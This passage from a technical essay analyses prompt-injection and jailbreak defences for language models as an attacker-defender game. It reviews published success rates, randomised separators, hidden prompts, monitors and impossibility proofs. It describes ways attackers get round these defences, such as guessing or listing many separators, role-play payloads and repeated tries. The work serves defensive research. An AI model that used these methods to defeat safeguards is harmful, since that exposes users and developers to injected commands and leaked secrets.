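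The solver task allows a stronger rule of this kind. Because the solver's verdict determines the right answer, the application can print that answer itself and ignore the model's conclusion. Huang and Deng prove that no planted note can then change the answer, as long as the formula matches the user's question and the solver's verdict is correct. They also report that in about half of the attacks that got past the hardened prompt, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then told the user the opposite. A monitor that checked only the repeated verdict would have approved all of these responses.

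Both tasks are narrow enough for a programmer to write down exactly what must not happen. Nobody can do that for "harmful content" or "an action the user didn't want", so developers often use a trained classifier instead. An attacker can fool a classifier much as they fool the main model. Nasr and colleagues attacked four such classifiers used with Gemini 2.5 Pro and succeeded at least 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth.

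### Whether a prompt adds delay or nothing

A defensive prompt that eventually fails may still make the attacker work harder, but results differ on how much harder, even for the same model. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries without a defensive prompt and 14 with spotlighting or sandwiching. In that test, the prompts barely increased the share of scenarios that survived or the time the attack took. Deep and colleagues needed between 490 and 2,770 attacks on the same model.

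The attackers' goals differed. In AgentDojo, the injected task is often something an agent might plausibly do, such as sending an email, and an attacker can present it as part of the job. A request for three passwords is harder to disguise as innocent when the developer's prompt forbids revealing them. The attacker also had to get all three in a single response.

The quality of the feedback probably mattered too. The search attack got a rating from 1 to 10 for every attempt, even when nothing had worked. The attacker in the secrets experiment also saw the responses, but its score stayed near zero until something leaked, which would produce the long flat stretches and sudden jumps that Deep and colleagues observed. If so, some of the delay came from a score that barely registered progress, and an attacker with better feedback might need far fewer messages.

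Among the AgentDojo results, those for GPT-5 Mini are the strongest evidence that a defensive prompt delays an attacker, and the table understates the delay. The median of 73.5 queries with spotlighting covers only the 47% of scenarios in which the search succeeded. Across all scenarios, the median would exceed the 800-query limit, because the search failed in over half of them. Without spotlighting, the search succeeded in three-quarters of scenarios within the same limit. Spotlighting therefore gave GPT-5 Mini some protection within 800 queries, though nobody has measured how long that protection would last with a higher limit.

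Even the longest delay, 2,770 attacks, would cost only about $28 to overcome if each attack cost one cent to write and send. That would deter someone merely curious about a chatbot's instructions, but not someone who expects to find a working access token.

A delay also doesn't necessarily give the developer a warning. Thousands of failed attempts on a live product might attract attention, but Pulipaka and colleagues searched for their attack on a different model and sent only the finished version to the targets. It still usually got past the GEPA suffix on Kimi-K2.6.

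## Hiding the prompt or choosing it at random

Attackers can search for a working attack most easily when the defensive prompt never changes and they can read it. A developer can remove either advantage by keeping the prompt secret or choosing it at random. A secret prompt stays the same for every request. With randomization, the developer can publish the list of prompts and the probability of each, then draw one for each request. Only the current draw has to stay secret, and only until the request is over.

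### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, should have to stay secret. Enemies learn designs from captured equipment and former insiders, and an army can't replace its cipher every time that happens. Nasr and colleagues apply this standard to language models by assuming that attackers know how a defense works. Otherwise, a defense could pass a test only because the attacker didn't know its design.

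A fixed defensive prompt has no separate key to replace, so if its text leaks, the developer has to write and test a new prompt. The text is hard to keep secret because it sits in the model's input and the model can repeat it. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, tested a defense that marks off the user's text with delimiters. Llama-3.3-70B repeated the delimiters in all 60 trials in which the user's text asked it to. Deep and colleagues' attackers also extracted secrets from prompts that told the model not to reveal them, though this took hundreds or thousands of messages.

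### A hidden prompt that attackers beat without reading it

Attackers can often succeed without knowing the text of a hidden prompt. *MELON* (2025) describes a defense for agents that relies on a hidden dummy prompt. The defense runs the model twice at each step. The normal run contains the user's task and the material that the agent's tools have returned. The other run replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools, and supplies all the returned material in one block. If the model calls a tool in that run, the instruction to do so probably came from the returned material. The defense records these calls and raises an alarm if a call in the normal run closely resembles one of them.

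Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with it. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but MELON still gave little protection. Their search attack uses the target's responses to improve, so it can make progress without a description of the defense. An attacker who knows about MELON's second run, which omits the user's task, can look for an injection that the model follows only when that task is present. The second run would then produce no matching call.

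Secrecy looked far more valuable when Mo and colleagues tested their hidden prefix. But they used generic attacks, and a search designed to beat that defense might have gained less from seeing the prefix.

### The best mixture of two prompts

In the earlier example with two prompts and two attacks, the best pure commitment was prompt 2, with a worst-case value of 0.8. Suppose the developer instead uses prompt 1 with probability p and prompt 2 otherwise, drawing afresh for each request. The attacks then succeed at these rates:

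attack 1: 0.1p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.7p

attack 2: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

Raising p makes attack 1 weaker and attack 2 stronger. The attacker will use the stronger attack, so the developer does best by setting p = 3/7, which makes the two equally strong.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 1 with chance 3/7, otherwise prompt 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

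The mixture has a worst case of 0.5, even though it uses prompt 1, the worse of the two prompts to use alone, almost half the time. The odds don't have to be exact, since an even draw has a worst case of 0.55.

No other odds can do better than 0.5, because the attacker can also randomize. An attacker who tosses a coin between the two attacks succeeds half the time against prompt 1 and half the time against prompt 2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet like this in a finite game of pure opposition. Let x stand for the defender's odds over prompts and y for the attacker's odds over attacks, and let s be the average success rate under those odds. The minimax theorem is

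min over x of max over a of s(x, a) = max over y of min over d of s(d, y)

When each side had to pick a single option, the result in the example was 0.8 if the defender moved first and 0.2 if the attacker did. When both sides can pick at random, with odds they choose, the result is 0.5 in either order, so the developer loses nothing by publishing its odds.

Using a hidden fixed prompt amounts to drawing from a mixture only once. Suppose the developer picks one of the two prompts with the same 3/7 odds and keeps it secret. The attacker's first try succeeds half the time, as it would against a fresh draw, but its result is now evidence about which prompt is in use. If attack 1 works, the hidden prompt is prompt 2 with 91% probability, and the attacker should use attack 1 again. If attack 1 fails, it is prompt 1 with 77% probability, and the attacker should switch to attack 2. In both cases,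 the second try succeeds 74% of the time. An attacker who eventually works out which prompt is in use will succeed 84% of the time on average. Against fresh draws, the success rate per try never rises above 50%, however long the attacker experiments.

### When the best odds are fragile

The mixture behaves differently if attackers also care about effort. Suppose attack 2 takes effort worth 0.38 to the attacker and attack 1 takes none. The attacker's average payoffs are then

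attack 1: 0.8 − 0.7p

attack 2: 0.2 + 0.7p − 0.38

The attacker prefers attack 1 when p is below 0.7. Within that range, the developer wants p as high as possible because attack 1 does badly against prompt 1. At exactly 0.7, both attacks are worth 0.31 to the attacker. Attack 1 then succeeds 31% of the time and attack 2 succeeds 69% of the time.

Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed in 2010 that in almost all games, such ties need not reduce the leader's payoff by more than a negligible amount. In Bulinski and colleagues' version, even when ties are broken against the leader, it can get as close as it likes to the best payoff it could get if they were broken in its favor. In the example, if the developer uses prompt 1 only 69% of the time, the attacker strictly prefers attack 1, which succeeds 31.7% of the time.

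Bulinski and colleagues' own result, from June 2026, concerns the best odds rather than the payoff. In almost all games, the best commitment is either pure or, as in the example, mixed and unstable, meaning that the follower has another reply that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. The leader's loss is seldom small. If the leader's payoffs are random numbers between −W and W, and W is large, the chance that the best commitment is mixed and the loss is at most Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W.

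These two results are consistent, but a developer who keeps p just below the value at which the two attacks tie is relying on the attacker to tell which is better. When p is 0.69, attack 1 is better for the attacker by only 0.014, and an attacker who mistakenly uses attack 2 will succeed 68% of the time. Lowering p to 0.6 widens the margin to 0.14, but attack 1 then succeeds 38% of the time.

In a game of pure opposition, every best commitment is stable, so the 3/7 mixture doesn't have this weakness. These games can be exceptions to a theorem about almost all games because they make up a vanishingly small share of the total.

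### Universal attacks

When attacks take no effort, the attacker may also have a third, universal attack, which works whichever prompt in the defender's set is in use. If it succeeds 70% of the time against either prompt, no mixture of the two can have a worst-case value below 0.7, and any p from 1/7 to 5/7 reaches that value. Randomizing then lowers the worst-case value from 0.8 to 0.7, a third of the previous reduction. If the universal attack succeeded 80% of the time, randomizing would gain nothing.

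The same limit applies to any list of prompts:

worst-case value of a mixture ≥ max over a of min over d of s(d, a)

Each attack has a lowest success rate across the prompts on the list, and the right-hand side is the highest of these rates. Adding prompts to the list helps only if some of the new ones resist the universal attack.

Some evidence suggests that attacks on defensive prompts often work across different prompts. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on models with defensive prompts and the types that worked on the same models without them. An injection that presents its demand as a necessary step in the user's task doesn't depend on which delimiters surround it, so choosing them at random probably wouldn't stop it. But finding that the same type of attack works against several prompts is weaker evidence than finding that the same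 text does, and Nasr and colleagues did not test a mixture of prompts.

### Repeated tries

The mixture's 0.5 is a rate per try. If an attacker can send the same input five times and each one meets a fresh draw, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.5)^5 ≈ 0.97

With the universal attack, which succeeds at a rate of 0.7, it is above 0.99.

Repeating an attack also helps against a fixed prompt when the model picks its tokens at random. Attack 1 has a 0.8 chance of succeeding against prompt 2, so at least one of five tries almost always succeeds. But suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and an attack works against half the prompts on the developer's list. If the developer picks one prompt at random and keeps it, the attack works either every time or never, so repeating it doesn't change its 50% chance of success. If the developer picks a prompt at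 random for each request, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 97%.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage an attacker gains from repeated attempts the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, the chance that it does so N times in a row is p^N, which falls toward zero as N grows unless p is 1. A deterministic version that reuses the same random numbers each time has the same average accuracy on a single try, but it gives the same answer whenever the attacker resubmits the same image.

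They tested this on randomized smoothing, a method that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, labels each copy and takes the majority vote. As the attacker repeated the same input, the randomized version became less robust than the deterministic one. This happened even with 100 copies per vote, the number the method's inventors used.

Lucas and colleagues advise developers to avoid randomness where they can if attackers know the defense. Their evidence is limited because the attacker in the repetition test only resubmits one input. An attacker who varies the input can learn about a fixed prompt, as the example of the hidden draw shows. One of their tests also suggests that a little randomness can help. Under attack, a defense that adds noise to a picture and then removes it kept 88% accuracy when the noise was random, but only 67% when it used one fixed noise pattern. Cycling through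 three fixed patterns brought accuracy back to 88%.

Where a single success can do serious harm, limiting the number of tries will probably help more than adjusting the odds.

### Results from image classifiers

Most of the theory on randomized defenses concerns image classifiers. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a two-class game in which the attacker can change each input only slightly and pays a penalty for doing so. They proved that if the attacker and defender each commit to a single strategy, at least one of them can gain by switching. They also proved that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture has a lower worst-case risk. The mixture combines that classifier with a second one, the best response to the optimal attack on the first. An attack that fools one of them then tends to fail against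 the other.

Pinot and colleagues also proved that an attack designed to work on every classifier is never as good as one tailored to a known classifier. In the prompt example, the universal attack's 0.7 is below the tailored attacks' 0.9 and 0.8, but it still removes most of the benefit of randomizing.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Pinot and colleagues' mixture of two neural networks labeled 55% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single network with adversarial training. Two years later, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the attack had been too weak because it followed the average of the two networks' gradients. If one change would fool the first network and a different change would fool the second, following the average can produce a change in between that fools neither.

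Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack targets the mixture's networks one at a time and keeps a change to the input only if it doesn't make the mixture more accurate. Under this attack, the mixture did worse than a single adversarially trained network. A developer could make the same mistake with prompts by testing a mixture with a search built for a single prompt.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomize too. They proved that the minimax equality holds for classifiers if the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, and the attacker can move each input by at most a fixed distance. A small example shows why randomizing helps. Half of the inputs lie at 0 on a line and belong to class A. A quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these belong to class B. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One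 classifier assigns class B only to inputs below −0.5, and the other only to inputs above 0.5.

Against either classifier alone, the attacker can make it misclassify every input. If the defender picks between the two by coin toss, the attacker has to guess whether to move an input from 0 to −1 or to +1, and guesses right half the time. This lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4. The risk falls no further because moving a class B input to 0 fools both classifiers, which makes it a universal attack for those inputs.

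Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turned this into a general formula:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − matching penny gap

The gap measures how much of the mixture an attacker could fool with separate changes but can't fool with any single change. Mixing beats the best member only if the gap is larger than the members' average risk minus the best member's risk. With the 3/7 odds, the two prompts' average worst case is 0.843 and the mixture's is 0.5, so the gap is 0.343. That is well above the required 0.843 − 0.8 = 0.043. The universal attack shrinks the gap to 0.143.

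Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also found that randomizing isn't needed with two classes, because any randomized classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust. For a mixture, this counterpart adds up the members' weighted votes and compares the total with a suitable threshold. This is consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues, who penalize the attacker and consider a narrower set of classifiers. The two-class result can fail when there are more classes. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study that case in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* and concluded that randomization can be crucial.

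A developer could imitate the voting rule by running the model under both prompts and refusing if either run refuses. If the two runs fail independently, attack 1 succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and attack 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, both far below the mixture's 0.5. The universal attack still succeeds with probability 0.49. Running both prompts doubles the computation and lowers benign utility, because a harmless request must get past both.

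### Which assumptions fail for prompts

The minimax equality also holds for prompts. Prompts and attacks form finite sets, so von Neumann's theorem applies without Meunier and colleagues' technical conditions. But the equality doesn't guarantee that randomizing helps, because it also holds when every prompt fails against the same attack.

An attacker who alters a picture has to keep it looking unchanged to a person, but a jailbreak can be any text that fits in the model's input. This gives the attacker far more room to find one that works against every prompt on the list.

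Pinot and colleagues' guarantee of a gain also assumes that the defender can build the classifier that works best against a given attack. A developer can choose only among prompts that keep the model useful, and perhaps none of them stops the best attack on the current prompt. Their penalty on the attacker is also doubtful, since sending another message takes almost no effort. Their assumption that the attacker doesn't randomize doesn't affect the worst case, because once the defender has published the odds, some single attack does at least as well as any mixture of attacks.

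It is also hard to find good odds for choosing among the prompts. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that shifts probability toward the networks with lower loss while adjusting each network's weights in small steps. A developer can shift probability between prompts in the same way, but can't adjust a prompt's text in arbitrarily small steps.

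### Random separators

Wang and colleagues proposed a randomized defense against prompt injection called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling. For each request, the program picks a pair of separators at random from a list, places them around the user's text, and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. This is meant to stop attackers from inserting a fake closing separator, which they can do when they know the real one.

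Suppose the attacker knows the whole list of n separator pairs and guesses one at random. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct guess always succeeds. Let P be the average chance that the attack succeeds after a wrong guess. Then

breach chance = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × P

The defense uses 84 separators with an average P of 5% or less, where P is the success rate of attacks that don't depend on the separator. If P is 5%, the chance of a breach is about 6.1%. With 1,000 separators it would be about 5.1%, and no number of separators would bring it below 5%, because P has the same effect as a universal attack. At 6.1% per try, an attacker who can make repeated, independent tries has an even chance of success after 11.

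Wang and colleagues measured P on variants of preset attacks. They started with 100 separators, tested them against variants of their 20 strongest attacks and kept 20 separators that failed less than 20% of the time. A language model then wrote new versions of the best ones over several rounds. Long separators with repeated symbols and explicit labels such as "BEGIN" did best, and emoji did worst. Scores against the attacks used to choose the separators overstate how well those separators would do against new attacks. Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

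The wording used to explain the separators mattered at least as much as choosing them at random. Wang and colleagues tested five explanations on GPT-3.5, using the same list of separators each time. The attack success rate was 21% with the best explanation and 95% with the worst, so random separators gave almost no protection when the explanation was poor.

In their main test, Wang and colleagues ran 1,200 preset attacks five times each. The average success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama-3.3-70B, but rates varied widely by type of attack. Attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33% of the time on Llama, while those that used special characters to disrupt the format succeeded 0.4% of the time. Role-playing doesn't require knowing the separator, so a random separator would be least likely to stop that kind of attack.

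### Fresh separators for every request

Wang and colleagues' list of 84 separators is small enough to leak, and it is already public. Dorzhiev and Liu replaced it with a generator that makes a new pair of separators for each request. The generator combines the time, a session number and a fresh random number, then scrambles them into 24 characters that go inside a labeled marker. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because anyone can read the method and only the random number has to stay secret. A model can still reveal the marker when asked, but the marker will never be used again.

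They compared the two versions using payloads from earlier research, including one with a claim of urgency and substituted characters that disguise its words. Each cell in the table covers 100 attempts with one payload.

| Model and payload | Separators from the list | Fresh separators |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, disguised and urgent | 88% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, disguised and urgent | 45% | 38% |
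| Llama-3.3-70B, overrides the task | 9% | 0% |

The fall from 88% to 38% is much too large to be chance, but the fall from 45% to 38% is not statistically significant. On Llama, another payload that splits its instruction into pieces dropped from 26 successes in 30 attempts to 4. Even at the reduced rate of 38%, an attacker making five independent attempts would succeed at least once 91% of the time.

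Dorzhiev and Liu attribute the improvement to unpredictable boundaries, but their experiment doesn't support that explanation. Unpredictability helps only against an attacker who would otherwise adapt, and their payloads were fixed templates, chosen without using knowledge of the list. A fixed attack's success rate against a randomly drawn separator is the average of its success rates against the separators on the list, so at least one of them must do as well alone as the random draw does.

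Wang and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. With 84 separators, removing the attacker's chance of a correct guess lowers the success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. A drop of 50 points must therefore come almost entirely from a lower P, meaning that the new separators work better even when the attacker guesses wrong. This is plausible because the new separators are long and carry explicit labels, the features that Wang and colleagues had found most effective. Generating one of the new pairs and reusing it for every request would test this explanation. If the success rate stayed near 38%, the form of the separators would explain the gain.

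Unpredictability could still matter against an attacker who uses the list. The formula allows one guess per input, but nothing stops an attacker from putting many separators into the same text. With k different guesses, and if wrong guesses do no harm to the attack, the formula becomes

breach chance = k/n + ((n − k)/n) × P

An attacker who listed 42 of the 84 separators in one input would have a 52.5% chance of a breach, rising to 100% with all 84. Generating a new separator each time would prevent this, because 24 scrambled characters allow about 10^29 possibilities, too many to list. It might not stop an injection that refers to the closing marker without quoting it, since the model can see the marker even though the attacker can't. Dorzhiev and Liu used fixed payloads, so they didn't test an attacker who lists many separators or one who searches for a way around markers that change every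 time.

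## Whether every fixed prompt must have a successful attack

Attackers who searched against a known prompt usually found an attack that worked on at least some models. Experiments can't show that every possible prompt has a successful attack, so several researchers have looked for a mathematical proof. No proof so far covers real language models in general, because each depends on premises that a particular deployment may not meet. Some fixed defenses also have guarantees against limited kinds of attack.

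### The order of "for every" and "there is"

Call an attack successful if its chance of working, s(d, a), reaches some threshold t. Without a threshold the question would be trivial. A model that picks tokens at random gives almost any answer some tiny probability, so even an innocent question could produce harmful output once in a trillion tries. Two claims are then easy to confuse:

for every prompt d, there is an attack a with s(d, a) ≥ t

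there is an attack a such that, for every prompt d, s(d, a) ≥ t

The lower claim is much stronger, because it requires one attack that beats every prompt. In the earlier example with two prompts and two attacks, when t is 0.8, attack 2 beats prompt 1 and attack 1 beats prompt 2. Every prompt therefore has a successful attack, but neither attack beats both prompts. The developer can still gain by drawing a prompt at random, which would not help against a universal attack. Majumdar and Chavan give an example with infinitely many defenses, where defense n blocks attacks 1 through n, so every defense misses some attack but no single attack beats every defense.

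Neither claim covers how hard a successful attack is to find. A 20-digit combination lock has a combination that opens it, but a thief trying a billion combinations per second would need over 3,000 years to try them all.

### A model as a mixture of good and bad behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

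P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model has read anything. A model learns from many kinds of writing, some toxic and some polite. Each sentence has a behavior score from −1 to +1, and sentences from the ill-behaved source average at most γ, a negative number, whatever text comes before them.

Reading a prompt changes the weights. After prompt s, the odds that the model continues as the ill-behaved source are

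α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that is far more likely to come from the ill-behaved source than from the well-behaved one therefore shifts the model toward bad behavior. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two sources stay distinguishable, so that each extra sentence drawn from the ill-behaved source adds more than some fixed amount β to the logarithm of the odds, on average. A long enough prompt can then overcome any starting weight, provided that α is not zero. They prove that some prompt of the following length, in sentences, brings the model's average score below γ + ε:

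(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making bad behavior a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a length of one to seven sentences, even though α is at most about one in 66 million.

### How much an aligning prompt helps

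Wolf and colleagues then put a fixed aligning prompt of n sentences before the attack. The attack length that their theorem guarantees to be enough becomes roughly

length without the aligning prompt + (β′/β) × n + (σ/β) × √(n/δ) + 1

Each aligning sentence shifts the log odds toward good behavior by at most β′ on average, and σ limits how much the shifts vary. The attacker has to undo these shifts, so the attack length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt. The result holds with probability 1 − δ.

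For a trait called agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 20, β′ at 30 and σ² at 50. With δ at 0.1, a ten-sentence aligning prompt raises the length at which an attack is guaranteed to succeed from one or two sentences to about 21. An attack that long would easily fit in a modern model's input, which can hold whole books, but not in a web form that accepts 200 characters. A developer can't rely on such a limit, though, because a shorter attack may also succeed.

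The theorem also doesn't cover every defensive prompt. It applies to aligning text drawn at random from the well-behaved source, and a prompt found by computer search may be very different from typical well-behaved text. It assumes the aligning text comes before the attack, so it doesn't cover a defensive suffix.

The most questionable premise is that the ill-behaved source stays bad after any text. This assumes that no defensive prompt can make that source behave well. It is also a much stronger assumption than a non-zero probability of harm. Suppose a model produces a harmful sentence 1% of the time, whatever it has read. No prompt can raise that rate, so no attack can reach a threshold of, say, 50%. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because one harmful sentence doesn't make the next more likely.

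Real models become more likely to continue in a given style after reading examples of it, so the mixture is a reasonable approximation. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B that they had trained to behave badly. A few sentences written by this copy were enough to make the original chat model behave badly too, and the default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. But these experiments tested traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so they are weaker evidence about outputs that developers heavily train models to refuse.

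### An argument from incompleteness

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The argument uses a later version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev assumes that prompts can be any length and shows that infinitely many are then forbidden, since adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt.

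The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them when n is a million. A program could then search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it found a prompt with such a proof, and output that prompt. The program would need about 20 bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. This contradicts the proved statement, so the checker can't prove such statements once n is large enough.

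Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without computing that length. For example, suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "purple". There are infinitely many such prompts, and the theorem applies to them, but one line of code can block them all. The search program in the proof also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so it must already be able to recognize them.

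Vassilev also states the theorem for models with a limited input length. The forbidden prompts for such a model form a finite list, and a filter containing the whole list would block exactly those prompts. Vassilev is right that nobody could test every input, and nobody could write out the list either, but these are practical limits that the incompleteness argument does not establish.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a more precise result about filters that check a model's output. If the model can produce any string, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever take a harmful action is not. Any program can be rewritten so that its only harmful action comes at the very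 end. A perfect filter would then reveal whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The blocked permitted outputs can still be rare in ordinary use, because some finite set of outputs accounts for, say, 99.9% of it. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs in that set lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of ordinary outputs. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for every policy, though no general method can construct it. So a developer doesn't have to choose between safety and usefulness because of undecidability alone. The harder problem is that nobody can list the safe answers to everything people might ask.

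### Attacks built from combinations of skills

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds a different source of advantage for the attacker. In this game, the attacker disguises a harmful intent with one or more skills, such as metaphor, poetry or technical jargon. The defender is a filter that divides a limited budget of effort, c, among all pairs of an intent and a combination of skills. The effort assigned to a pair is the chance of catching that attack, up to a maximum of 1. The attacker picks the combination with the least protection.

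In the simplest version, effort spent on one combination gives no protection against any other. The defender then has to spread its effort evenly over the combinations, because any weak one would attract the attacker. It does best to spend everything on the most common intent. If that intent has probability p and there are N combinations, the equilibrium attack success rate is

1 − (c/N) × p

Suppose there are ten skills, five equally common intents and a budget of 10.

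| Skills per attack | Possible combinations | Attack success rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% |
| 2 | 45 | 96% |
| 3 | 120 | 98% |

The attacker has the advantage because the number of combinations grows much faster than the budget. This depends heavily on the assumption that protection against one combination doesn't carry over to others. If effort against one combination protected equally against all the others, one unit per intent would be enough, and a budget of 5 would stop every attack in this example. A defensive prompt is probably somewhere between these extremes, since a rule against helping with weapons may work against some disguises and not others.

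Combining more skills also makes the answer less useful to the attacker, for example when it is hidden in layers of metaphor. Wu and colleagues prove that if usefulness eventually falls to zero as skills are added, the best number to combine is finite. In their experiments, an attack counted as successful if the answer got past the filter and a judge model rated it at least slightly useful for the original intent. On GPT-3.5, the success rate rose from 20% with a choice of two skills to 45% with a choice of ten. Combining two of the ten skills at a time raised it only to 50%, although this allows 45 combinations. Evidently, either some protection carried over or the extra disguise made answers less useful.

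Wu and colleagues also propose a defense that misleads the attacker. The system appears to accept a disguised request but gives a harmless, uninformative answer. The attacker concludes that the disguise works and keeps using it, while the defender concentrates on that disguise. The number of combinations then no longer matters, and the result is the same as if protection carried over completely.

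This defense works only if the attacker believes the false signal. An attacker who knows the defense, as in a leader-follower game, would ignore the signal, and one who checks whether the answers are useful would soon notice the deception. Wu and colleagues forced the attacker to use the best-defended combinations, rather than testing whether the deception works. This cut the success rate by 71% on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4, which shows how much a successful deception might reduce it. Even then, about 31% of attacks on GPT-4 succeeded.

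### Fixed defenses that do hold

A prompt that made the model refuse everything would have no successful attack, so any claim that every prompt can be beaten must be limited to prompts that let the model answer some benign requests. But telling the model to refuse every request doesn't guarantee that it will, since Llama-2 could not reliably follow even the purple rule. Only code that discards the model's answers can guarantee that every request is refused.

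A narrow task can be both safe and useful. Suppose a model sorts customer emails into four departments, and the application accepts only their names as answers. No email can make this system reveal a password or explain how to build a weapon. But this protection comes from the application, and an attacker may still get an email sent to the wrong department. A wrong answer could be serious if the four choices were "approve", "reject", "refund" and "close account".

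For open-ended tasks, some defenses have a guarantee against a limited set of attacks. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, developed one called erase-and-check. It relies on a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. Against attacks that add up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole input.
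2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, repeating until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the input if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If the filter recognizes the original request as harmful, an attacker cannot get it through by adding up to d tokens, because one of the shortened versions the filter checks is the original request. This holds even if the attacker knows the entire procedure and has unlimited time to search.

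Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, with a fixed prompt telling it to classify text, recognized 92% of the harmful requests in their test set. A small classifier trained for the task recognized all of them. When an attacker adds text within the limit, the procedure is guaranteed to recognize at least the same percentages. With d at 20, the length of a standard GCG string, it correctly passed 97% of safe requests with Llama 2 and 98% with the classifier. It can wrongly flag a safe request because a shortened version may look worse than the original, as when "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill".

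Erasing from the end takes only 21 checks when d is 20. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere in the text, the number of checks grows very quickly. An input of 100 tokens with up to three scattered additions requires 166,751 checks.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a request that the attacker rewrites, translates or turns into a story, because deleting tokens then never recovers the original. Nor does it help with the 8% of requests that the Llama 2 filter missed in the first place. In terms of the game, the maximum is over a small set of attacks:

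worst-case value within the limit = max over a in A(d) of s(a)

where A(d) contains the original requests with up to d added tokens. A real attacker can choose from a far larger set.

### Robustness belongs to a model and a prompt together

So far s(d, a) has left out the model, because the game assumes that it stays the same. Writing m for the model makes the dependence visible:

worst-case value of m and d = max over a of s(m, d, a)

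A prompt's worst-case value depends on the model it runs on, which is why Pulipaka and colleagues' plain rule could work perfectly on one model and hardly at all on another. If a provider updates the model behind a product, the developer's earlier tests may no longer apply, even if the prompt hasn't changed. An impossibility result for one model is likewise weak evidence about the next one.

One way to improve the model is to train it to rank the developer's instructions above other text. The training uses examples where the two conflict, such as when the developer asks for a summary of a web page that contains a command to forward the user's email, and rewards answers that follow the developer. If it works, the model learns to treat commands in a web page as information rather than instructions, and the same defensive prompt has more influence over the answer.

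In Wolf and colleagues' model, such training would lower β for text from users and tools, since each sentence of an attack would shift the odds less. With log 1/α at 20 and ε at 0.1, reducing β from 20 to 2 raises the length at which the theorem guarantees a successful attack from 1.2 sentences to 12. If β fell to zero, the theorem would no longer guarantee one.

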